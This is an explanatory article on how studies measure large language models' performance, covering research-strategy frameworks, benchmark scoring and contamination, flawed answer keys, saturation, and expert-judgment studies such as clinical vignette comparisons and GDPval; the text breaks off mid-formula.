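# How studies measure the performance of large language models: laboratory experiments, judgment studies, simulations and field studies

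## What kinds of study can measure a language model's performance?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Developers train it on books, articles, websites and other writing until it can reproduce the patterns of language. Users type in questions or instructions, called prompts, and the response may be a sentence, an email, a summary or working software. Some developers also connect a model to tools such as a web browser or a code editor and let it work through a task in many steps. Such a system is called an agent. Treude and Storey (2025) write in *Generative AI and Empirical Software Engineering* that these systems are harder to measure than ordinary programs partly because the same prompt can produce different answers.

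Someone who asks how well a model performs may want to know whether it can do a task, whether it helps a person do the task, or whether its use improves results in practice. A good result on one of these questions does not guarantee a good result on the others. For example, a model that supports clinical decisions might receive a doctor's notes and return possible diagnoses or a warning about a treatment. The model may name the right disease but not help the doctor, because the doctor had already thought of it or never looked at the suggestion. Even if the model improves the doctor's decisions, patients may recover no sooner, for instance because the clinic has run out of the drug they need.

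AI safety researchers use nearly the same categories. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) separates capability, human interaction and systemic impact. It uses the example of misinformation to explain that testing a system alone can show whether it tends to produce false statements, but the risk also depends on the people who read them and the society they live in. Few studies compare two of these categories directly, because the questions, the users' aims and the scoring usually all change when researchers move from a standard test to people chatting with a model. *ChatBench* (2025) addressed this problem by using the same 396 questions to compare the model alone with people using the model.

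### The ABC framework

Stol and Fitzgerald (2018), in *The ABC of software engineering research*, described a similar problem in software engineering, where overviews of methods disagreed about which methods to cover and what to call them. They adapted a scheme by the social scientist Joseph McGrath to their field and tried it on 75 articles. ABC stands for three things a researcher wants: results that generalise over actors (A), precise measurement and control of behaviour (B), and a realistic context (C).

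No single study can maximize precision, realism and generality at once. Suppose a researcher wants to measure exactly how doctors use a model's advice. She can give every doctor the same cases, fix the time allowed and record the screen, but each step makes the session less like ordinary work in a clinic. If she observes a clinic without intervening, she keeps the realism but can't tell whether a change came from the model or from something else, such as a new head nurse, and her findings apply only to that clinic. If she surveys two thousand doctors, she can draw conclusions about doctors in general, but only about what they remember and choose to report.

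More funding can ease the constraint somewhat, since a trial in forty clinics generalises better than a trial in one and is just as realistic. The claim is only that no design reaches the maximum on all three counts. Stol and Fitzgerald go further in *Guidelines for Conducting Software Engineering Research*, arguing that field studies can never support statistical generalisation, though a researcher may still generalise from one to a theory.

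Study designs can be classified by their obtrusiveness and generalisability. Obtrusiveness is how much the researcher intrudes on the setting, and therefore how much control they have over it. Generalisability ranges from specific contexts and systems to universal ones. The designs fall into four kinds of setting, each with two research strategies.

| Setting | Strategy | Obtrusiveness | Context | Comparison in the framework |
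|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (exists without the research) | Field study (maximum C) | Less | Specific | Jungle |
| Natural | Field experiment | More | Specific | Nature reserve |
| Contrived (built for the research) | Experimental simulation | More | Specific | Flight simulator |
| Contrived | Laboratory experiment (maximum B) | More | Universal | Test tube |
| Neutral (the place does not matter) | Judgment study | More | Universal | Courtroom |
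| Neutral | Sample study (maximum A) | Less | Universal | Referendum |
| Non-empirical (no new observations) | Formal theory | Less | Universal | Jigsaw puzzle |
| Non-empirical | Computer simulation | Less | Specific | Weather forecast |

### Where studies of language models belong

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Running a model on one is a laboratory experiment, even though it requires no laboratory or human participants. Stol and Fitzgerald include experiments on "programmed actors", such as algorithms and prototype tools, in this category, and they mention benchmarking by name. The researcher fixes the tasks and conditions and scores the output against the ground truth, meaning the answers that count as correct. To test a model for decision support, she might give it several hundred vignettes (short written cases) and count how often it names the diagnosis in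 the answer key.

Many tasks have no single correct answer. In a judgment study, a researcher asks selected people, or another model, to rate the outputs. For example, a panel of senior physicians might read a model's advice on fifty cases and grade how safe it is. The choice of judges matters a great deal, but the setting doesn't matter as long as nothing distracts them. Such panels are usually small, and Stol and Fitzgerald say that a judgment study seeks to generalise over the responses, not over the judges' profession.

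In an experimental simulation, recruited people do tasks designed by the researcher in a setting built to resemble real work. Doctors might work through vignettes, some with the model and some without it. Stol and Fitzgerald's example is a debugging study by Jiang and colleagues, who gave nine professional developers two bug reports from real applications and recorded their screens. Parts of the setup were artificial, since the researchers chose bugs that already had a fix, set some participants a time limit and offered a suggested repair. The less the setting resembles real work, the closer the study is to a laboratory experiment with human participants. *ChatBench*, which uses fixed questions, is towards that end of the range.

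In a field experiment, the researcher changes something in a setting that would exist anyway, such as a working clinic. If she assigns the change at random, the experiment is a randomised controlled trial. For example, she might randomly choose which clinicians receive decision support from a language model, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients, as in a trial in Kenyan clinics. In a field study, the researcher changes nothing. She visits a clinic that already uses the system, or reads its logs, and records when doctors open the advice and what they do next. The results of field experiments and field studies are both called field evidence.

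The remaining strategies contribute less to measuring performance. A sample study of decision support could survey thousands of doctors about how often they consult a model. A formal theory might work out how accurate the model's advice must be, compared with the doctor's own judgment, for following it to be worthwhile. A computer simulation could send imaginary patients through a clinic in which the model errs at an assumed rate.

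### Where the fit is awkward

The framework calls computer simulation non-empirical because everything that happens in the program follows from equations and values that somebody put there. In McGrath's words, "no new behavior transpires during the run of the simulation". Stol and Fitzgerald illustrate this with a simulation by Setamanit and colleagues of software teams in different time zones that hand work on at the end of each day. The results were computed without observing any teams. When the simulation left out communication and cultural barriers, the development cycle was 70% shorter than at a single site. When the researchers added those barriers, the same arrangement did considerably worse than a single site.

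A test with simulated users is partly a laboratory experiment and partly a simulation. A simulated user is a program, usually another language model, that plays the person who would use the system under test. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes a procedure in which the simulated user carries out a task by interacting with the system, and the researcher computes measures from the whole history of the session. In the clinical case, one model plays a doctor who describes a patient and asks follow-up questions, and the decision-support model responds. The test is a laboratory experiment on the decision-support model because its responses are new behaviour that nobody programmed in advance and that may surprise the researcher. The doctor, however, is an assumption, like the patients in the imaginary clinic. A finding about how the system responds to certain messages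 is therefore empirical, but a finding about how much it would help doctors depends on how closely the simulated doctor resembles real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users asked more questions than human users and were more polite.

A second difficulty is that the actor differs between kinds of study. In a benchmark run the actor is the model, so generalising over actors means generalising to other models, including future ones. In a simulation or a clinic trial the doctors are also actors, and the model is closer to a piece of equipment. If such a study covers many doctors but only one model, its result may generalise well to other hospitals but poorly to the model's successor.

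*A Disruptive Research Playbook for Studying Disruptive Innovations* (Storey et al., 2024) adapts McGrath's framework differently, which partly solves this problem. It puts studies without human participants, such as data mining and simulation, into a separate category called data strategies. These offer precise data and possibly generality, but less realism and less control over human subjects. A benchmark run would fit this category better than a laboratory category designed for studies of people. However, the category doesn't separate a controlled experiment on a model from the mining of an old archive. The ABC scheme keeps that distinction, as long as its users remember to check whether a study involved people.

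### Real data and real settings

A study's name can be misleading about its type. In a pilot evaluation, the US standards agency, NIST (2025), tested AI applications at three levels: model testing with a fixed set of prompts, red teaming (in which people try to make the application break its rules) and field testing. The field testers chatted with an application in the agency's test environment. They were asked to imagine that they wanted to plan a meal, plan a trip or learn about a television series without spoilers. Afterwards they reported in a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the meal. In the ABC framework, this field testing is an experimental simulation, because the setting existed only for the research and nobody checked whether the testers cooked the meal. An earlier NIST document described the conditions more accurately as "pseudo-real world".

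The same confusion arises over data. Some papers describe laboratory experiments as "real-world case studies" because the researchers used a company's operational data. Stol and Fitzgerald object to this description. The setting is still contrived, even though the data may be real. Suppose a researcher runs a model on ten thousand of a hospital's old patient records and compares its suggestions with the diagnoses on file. This is a laboratory experiment, because no doctor saw the suggestions, no patient's treatment depended on them, and the notes contain only what a doctor working without the model thought worth writing down.

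Old records can still support a field study if they document what the researchers are studying. Stol and Fitzgerald count an archival study of the Unix operating system's architecture as a field study because the archives contain the history that the researchers wanted to understand. By the same reasoning, logs from a clinic where doctors used decision support last year are field data about that use, but records from before the system arrived are not.

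### Three kinds of validity

Researchers describe the soundness of all these designs in terms of validity. Internal validity is the extent to which a result can be attributed to its claimed cause. In a clinic trial, random assignment protects internal validity by preventing doctors' enthusiasm for new technology from determining who gets the model. Benchmark comparisons need internal validity too. If one model received a carefully written prompt and the other a careless one, the gap between their scores may come from the prompts. External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. Roughly, control over behaviour (B) supports internal validity, while generality over actors (A) and realism (C) support external validity.

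The framework has no letter for construct validity, which Treude and Storey define as the extent to which a study measures what it claims to measure. A precise, well-controlled study can still lack it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) sets out the steps at which errors can enter, from a background concept to a systematised concept, then to a measurement instrument and the measurements themselves. In the clinical case, the background concept might be good clinical judgment. The researcher narrows it to choosing the right diagnosis from a written history, builds four hundred vignettes with an answer key, and obtains a score of, say, 85%. That score may be a reliable measure of choosing diagnoses from written histories, but whether it also measures clinical judgment depends on how the researcher narrowed the concept before running the model.

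Benchmark designers often leave this step unexamined. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025). About half of the articles discussed the validity of their benchmark, and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites earlier work in which high scores on medical-exam benchmarks did not predict performance on real clinical records. The exams and the records are both laboratory material, so the exam scores failed to predict performance even before anyone tried the model in a clinic.

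### Faulting a study for its design

Stol and Fitzgerald warn against faulting a study for limits inherent in its research strategy. They observe that reviewers dismiss case studies for lacking statistical generality and experiments for setting students "toy" problems, even though no other method would have escaped such limits. *Selecting Empirical Methods for Software Engineering Research*, by Easterbrook, Singer and colleagues, uses the example of an invented doctoral student, Jane, whose advisers disagree about how to study a tool for finding files. Her supervisor trusts only controlled laboratory experiments, because only there can she manipulate the cause and measure its effect. A practitioner on her committee thinks laboratory experiments are useless, because they leave out the distractions and mess of real projects. Easterbrook and colleagues advise combining methods, since each has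 different flaws, but researchers do not often do this. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026), on the work of establishing what a piece of software must do, finds that studies in that field are typically either controlled experiments or industrial case studies, and that few combine the two.

The warning covers only limits that no amount of care could remove, such as the absence of patients from a benchmark. It does not cover a faulty answer key or a comparison in which only one of the models got a decent prompt, since the researcher could have fixed those. It also does not cover conclusions that go beyond the design. Nobody should blame a vignette test for failing to measure recovery, but a hospital that buys the system because of that test, expecting its patients to recover faster, is relying on something the test never measured. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated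 Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, acknowledges that such evaluations cannot meet every objective and says they may be particularly useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or resources.

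## What does scoring a model against known answers show?

Most benchmarks score a model against ground truth. The score depends on both the model and a series of decisions by the researcher.

### How researchers produce a score

The researcher begins by choosing the tasks, which are always a sample from a much larger range of possible ones. Ideally, she defines that range and draws from it at random. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling even in part. Another 12.3% used only data that happened to be at hand, and 27.0% used such data for some of their tasks. Relying on convenient data can bias a score in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a maths exam that students sit without a calculator uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on that exam doesn't predict how well it handles awkward numbers.

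Next she decides which answers count as correct. In medicine these may be diagnosis codes from old charts or the consensus of an expert panel. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, warn that such standards vary widely in rigour. She also has to remove later events that could reveal the answer. If the model has to recognise sepsis, the record it reads must stop before the doctor orders antibiotics.

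Then she writes the prompt. A zero-shot prompt only describes the task, while a few-shot prompt adds worked examples. She also decides whether the model may use tools and, if the developer allows it, sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

Because a model's answers vary, one run is not enough. The research organisation Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro twice on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, once through the web app and once through its own software. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six of the 48 problems each time, but not the same six, and solved eight different problems across the two runs.

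Scoring is simplest when a program can check whether the output matches the answer key. In *Measuring what Matters*, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the score, while 17.1% used another model as judge and 13.0% used human ratings.

The last step is to work out how far the score could be off. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

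√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If a model gets 85% of 400 vignettes right, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about two standard errors either way, from 81.5% to 88.5%. Another model that scores 87% is therefore not clearly better, although comparing the two models' answers case by case gives a more precise comparison. Running the same vignettes again averages out the model's randomness but doesn't measure how it would do on other vignettes. Only 16.0% of the 445 benchmarks included an uncertainty estimate or statistical test.

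### Why this design is so common

Writing a good test can take experts weeks, but running it takes few resources. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks with about 1,050 hours of computing on a single type of chip. The study needed no patients or volunteers. Every model answers the same questions, and anyone with access to the same models can repeat the test.

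AI systems have recently solved several open problems in mathematics, but *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, points out that people announce the successes and not the failures, so nobody knows the success rate. The cost and the amount of help from mathematicians are often unknown too. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore picked 68 open problems in advance, allowed each model $300 per problem and gave no human guidance. When nobody knows the answers, a reliable checking procedure can replace an answer key. Here, the models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

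### Clinical cases and engineering requirements

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each vignette describes a patient's history, examination and laboratory results. The model then answers questions about the differential diagnosis (the diseases that could explain the case), the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment, along with some miscellaneous questions. Each model completed every vignette three times, and medical students compared its answers with the manual's answer key.

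Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. However, many models failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions, where any answer that was not fully correct counted as a failure. Both figures can be true because accuracy evidently includes partial credit. A model that names four of five plausible diseases gets most of the credit but still fails the question.

Rao and colleagues show that models do worse on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis when the marking is strict. They also conclude that models settle too early on one answer, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open, but no clinicians took the test, and the researchers say they did not design it for comparison with humans. They left optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered the scores, and used public vignettes, which may have raised them.

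The small number of cases is another limit. The 16,254 responses amount to 258 per model in each run, all about the same 29 patients. For right-or-wrong questions, an 85% score would have a standard error of 2.2 points if all 258 answers were independent, but 6.6 points if the model got either all or none of each patient's questions right. Rao and colleagues report standard errors of up to 2 points, but they interpret these as consistency across repeated runs, not as uncertainty from the small number of patients.

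They also propose a new score meant to reward balanced performance. They plot a model's accuracy in the five domains on five axes and measure the area of the resulting shape. As a share of the maximum, that area is (*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) / 5, where the letters are the five accuracies in order. A model with 0.8 in every domain scores 0.64. A model with 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 has the same average and scores 0.65, or 0.60 if its weak domains are not next to each other. The score therefore depends on the order of the axes and doesn't always reward balance. It ranked the 21 models almost exactly as plain accuracy did.

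In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, a second study, from requirements engineering, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic to find faults in 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Three members of the research team first judged every requirement separately, then agreed on an answer key. The key was a table with a row for each requirement and nine columns, seven for quality criteria such as "unambiguous" and "necessary" and two for "no issues" and "unsure". About 30 of the 117 cells contained an issue. Each model did the task 100 times.

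In a typical run, Claude Opus 4.7 found about 10 of the 30 issues and wrongly flagged about 10 of the 87 sound cells. It was therefore right in 87 of 117 cells, an accuracy of 74%, which is the same as a program that never flagged anything would score. GPT-5 found 47% of the issues but wrongly flagged 24% of the sound cells, compared with 11% for Opus 4.7. The paper's abstract attributes the 47% figure to an Anthropic model. GPT-5.5, released eight months after GPT-5, found only 30% of the issues.

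Shefa and colleagues stress that Opus 4.7 missed necessity issues in all 100 runs, but their published error rates are possible only if the answer key contained one necessity issue. The model therefore missed the same issue 100 times. The evidence on correctness is better, since the rates imply that the key contained nine correctness issues and the model typically missed eight. Both studies predate GPT-6 Astra, and neither can show how current models would do.

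### When real cases are rarer than test cases

A user who receives a warning from a model wants to know how likely it is to be right. Precision, the share of warnings that are correct, measures this. It depends on the model's sensitivity, which is the share of positive cases that it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of negative cases that it doesn't flag. It also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are positive.

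Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The table shows its results on 10,000 cases when half are positive, as in many test sets, and when only 2% are.

| | Balanced test set | 2% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 5,000 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (90% of positives) | 4,500 | 180 |
| Negative cases | 5,000 | 9,800 |
| Wrongly flagged (10% of negatives) | 500 | 980 |
| All flags | 5,000 | 1,160 |
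| Precision | 90% | 15.5% |

Both columns show the same model with the same 90% accuracy. But in the second setting, a doctor should expect more than five out of six warnings to be wrong. She may soon start ignoring the warnings, including the correct ones. Specificity would have to rise to about 98.2% for half of the warnings to be right.

The model could still help narrow a search. A clinic could examine the 1,160 flagged patients instead of all 10,000 and find 180 of the 200 cases. Whether that is worth doing depends on the cost of the examination and the harm from a missed case.

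The base rate also helps to explain why GPT-5's precision rose from 39% to 97% when Shefa and colleagues repeated their test on 20 requirements that students had written in 20 minutes. They suggest that models do better when faults are easy to see. This is probably part of the reason, since false alarms became much rarer. But GPT-5's published rates imply that about 58% of the cells in the students' set contained an issue, compared with 26% in the original set. Even if sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, this difference would have raised precision to roughly 73%.

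A hospital can redo the calculation with its own base rate if sensitivity and specificity are the same there. They may differ, because real patients often have less clear-cut symptoms than textbook cases. McKinney and colleagues suggest testing on consecutive patients so that unclear cases are included.

### Test items in the training data

If a question and its answer were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answer without being able to solve similar problems. Researchers call this contamination. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding ability, is especially exposed to it because its 500 problems come from real bug reports in 12 public software projects, where the repairs are also public. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the repair, and must write a change that passes hidden tests.

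*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned of the setting from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce about every problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a problem's ID number.

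OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but it did not estimate how many points this added to their scores. It has stopped reporting results on this benchmark.

Researchers can check for contamination by keeping some problems secret. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 secret. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the secret ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and contamination would have raised the score on the shared problems instead. With so few problems, however, the check could have missed a moderate effect. A model may also recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions.

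### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key usually lower strong models' scores the most, because strong models more often give correct answers where the key is wrong. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. One test, for example, rejected any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

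The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which were ones that were hard for its model. That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve these legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real progress, and a score well above 84% would have been a reason to suspect contamination. Tests can also be too lenient, since code that passes them may still fail an expert's review.

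FrontierMath had similar trouble, even though expert mathematicians wrote and checked its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43. Scores from before and after the update are therefore not directly comparable.

### Saturation

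A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI), describes how quickly FrontierMath Tier 4 became saturated. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

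This was a real gain in ability, but the tier is now saturated, so it can't show whether the next model is better. A test that is too hard has the same weakness. On the 68 open problems that Adamczewski and Bloom chose, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the four other models scored 0%, so the test cannot rank those four.

### Prompts and answer formats

Desai and colleagues used zero-shot prompts and compared their model rankings with those of HELM, an earlier project that used few-shot prompts. On ten shared benchmarks the rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). On four others, where models had to write a short answer that matched the key exactly, the correlation was only 0.25, probably because some models gave their answers in the wrong form.

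A benchmark's scoring format can matter more than its subject. Desai and colleagues examined benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. For example, one multiple-choice benchmark of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like other benchmarks of refusal.

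They also found a test of social bias whose accuracy score correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

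### Tasks without their context

*Measuring what Matters*, a review of benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024, found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks and 28.5% consisted entirely of invented tasks. It also found that 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting. The current figures may be different, because the review leaves out later benchmarks and tests that companies published on their own.

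Removing context often removes the hard part of the work. A vignette supplies the relevant history, but a doctor has to decide what to ask, and the patient may forget or omit something. Missing context can also limit the answer key. Shefa and colleagues dropped two standard criteria, whether a requirement is feasible and whether anyone can verify it, because they knew too little about the organisation that would build the device.

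### What can be inferred from a score

A low score in a controlled test is good evidence against using a model for that task unaided. If a model fails when it has all the necessary information in tidy form, it is unlikely to manage the same task alone in a busy workplace. Opus 4.7's detection rate of 33%, for example, is too low for it to be the only reviewer of an engineering specification. But this applies only to the model as tested. Shefa and colleagues used a simple prompt without examples and describe their results as a lower bound. A model with a low detection rate can still help a human reviewer if it finds faults that the human overlooks.

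Control also lets researchers find out why a model fails. To test whether randomness caused the missed issues, Shefa and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at five temperature settings and changed nothing else. The median detection rate stayed between 32% and 40%, with no trend. It would be very hard to test this in a working engineering office, where the documents, staff and deadlines change from week to week.

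A high score is weaker evidence. To conclude from a score of 85% on 400 vignettes that a model will help its patients, a hospital needs several further premises:

1. The answer key is correct, the model had not seen the vignettes, and the score does not depend on an unusually favourable prompt.
2. The vignettes resemble the hospital's patients, both in difficulty and in how common each disease is.
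3. Doctors will enter the information that the vignettes supplied, and the hospital will use the same version of the model with the same instructions and tools.
4. Doctors will notice good advice and follow it, and will reject enough of the bad advice.
5. Their decisions will be better than the ones they would have made without the model.
6. Those decisions will lead to better health.
7. The benefit will outweigh the time, money and false alarms.

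Better benchmarks can support the premise about the score, and a test on the hospital's own records can show whether the cases are similar. Testing the model alone cannot establish the other premises.

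## When can people's judgments replace known answers?

Many requests to a language model have no single correct answer. Doctors asked to write a discharge letter for the same patient would all write different letters, many of them good. A program can count how many words a model's letter shares with a doctor's, but a letter that says "start warfarin" where the doctor wrote "stop warfarin" would score very well. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* that such counts measure similar wording, not medical correctness.

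Ratings from a judgment study can replace an answer key if the judges know enough to notice errors, agree with one another well beyond chance, and care about the same qualities as the people who will use the output.

### How a judgment study works

The researcher first chooses the judges. Their expertise matters, and so does their familiarity with the setting where the advice will be used. A hospital specialist may mark down advice that suits a rural clinic, because her own hospital would order a scan.

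Next, the researcher blinds the judges by hiding who or what wrote each output, since they may be harsher or more lenient towards a machine. With names removed, judges may still recognise an author by style.

The judges then either score each output or compare outputs. When scoring, they usually follow a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a scale for each. A rubric can show that advice was accurate but incomplete, but two judges may give the same output different scores. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two outputs for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. People find this easier to do consistently, but the result shows only which output was better, and both may be dangerous. Pairwise comparison also requires many more judgments as the number of models grows. Scoring ten models takes ten ratings per task, while comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons.

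Finally, the researcher combines the judgments by averaging them, taking a majority vote or asking the judges to resolve their disagreements. Averages can hide rare disasters. A model whose advice is rated 5 in 99 cases and 1 in the hundredth averages 4.96.

### Agreement beyond chance

If two judges often disagree about the same output, its rating depends on who read it. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs that both judges rate the same way, but this can be misleading when most outputs are acceptable, because two judges who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance.

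| | Doctor B accepts | Doctor B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A accepts | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Doctor A rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. But two doctors who each accepted 90% at random, without reading anything, would both accept 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

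Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each doctor had accepted half of the outputs and they had still agreed on 90% of them, kappa would have been 0.80.

The low figure reflects real disagreement, since the doctors agreed on only five of the 15 pieces of advice that at least one of them rejected. However, kappa can also be low just because nearly all the outputs are good, which leaves little variation to agree about, so it helps to report the percentage agreement too. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a gap of three points more than a gap of one.

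Low agreement among judges does less damage to an average than to a single rating. If judges err at random, their errors largely cancel out over several hundred outputs. A preference that all the judges share still biases the average, and kappa doesn't reveal it because kappa measures only agreement between judges.

### Kenyan doctors and five models

In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) used a rubric to compare five models with Kenyan clinicians. Nurses in three counties wrote thousands of vignettes about situations from their work, and the researchers drew 507 of them, covering twelve areas such as child health and palliative care. The clinicians were 51 medical graduates, most with less than a year's experience, who wrote their answers by hand as if advising a nurse. The models,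 which included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, answered the same vignettes in mid-2025.

Six family physicians with at least ten years' experience rated the answers without being told who had written them. Two physicians independently scored each answer from 1 to 5 in eleven domains. If their scores differed by one point, the lower score was used, and if they differed by more, the physicians discussed the case. The table gives mean scores for seven of the domains, and a higher score is better in each.

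| Domain | Clinicians | Models (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Shows expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Omits nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Any harm would be minor | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Harm is unlikely | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Contains nothing unnecessary | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Avoids demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

Agreement between the physicians was poor. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the clinicians' answers, depending on the domain, and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models'. The models' figures are low partly because most of their answers were probably rated 4 or 5. But random disagreement is very unlikely to have produced gaps of one to two points over 500 vignettes. The researchers discarded 231 poor or incomplete clinician answers before sampling and another 15 afterwards, which if anything favoured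 the clinicians.

A more serious worry is that the physicians may have shared a preference for a certain kind of answer. The clinicians' median answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. A longer answer has more room for rare diagnoses and warnings, and the physicians could have recognized from its length and structure that a machine wrote it. Length can't fully explain the results, because the five models scored similarly despite large differences in length, and the physicians did not find the longer answers padded.

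The two groups also had different tasks. The clinicians were advising a nurse and could assume that she knew the basics, whereas the prompt told each model to act as a professor of primary healthcare and use local guidelines. A doctor who leaves out what any nurse knows therefore loses points. Mwaniki and colleagues say that the scores do not show clinical equivalence. The study is good evidence that these models could write fuller and more guideline-based advice than junior doctors writing briefly by hand, but weaker evidence about whose advice a busy nurse would prefer.

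### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used pairwise comparison on a wider range of work. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations, including law, nursing, journalism and engineering, and asked them to turn work they had done into tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the product the professional made in response, such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a slide deck. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks.

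For those 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled work from humans and models. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Blinding was again imperfect, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human product. Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

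The win rate does not distinguish a narrow loss from a catastrophic one. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate the GPT-5 products that had lost, and the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's product was actually the better one.

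The task prompts are also unusually detailed. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

A model can improve overall and still score lower on this kind of test. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval and rates models on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into points. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it beat Sol on the company's overall index. On the usual Elo scale, a 45-point gap means that judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took about half as many steps per task as Sol.

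### From 100 times faster to 1.12 times

OpenAI announced GDPval with the claim that leading models can do its tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts", as Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recalls. That figure compares the time a model takes to produce a file with the time an expert takes to do the job. For GPT-5 the ratio was 90. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what happens if an expert reviews the model's product and does the whole task herself when it isn't good enough. The expected time is

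*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

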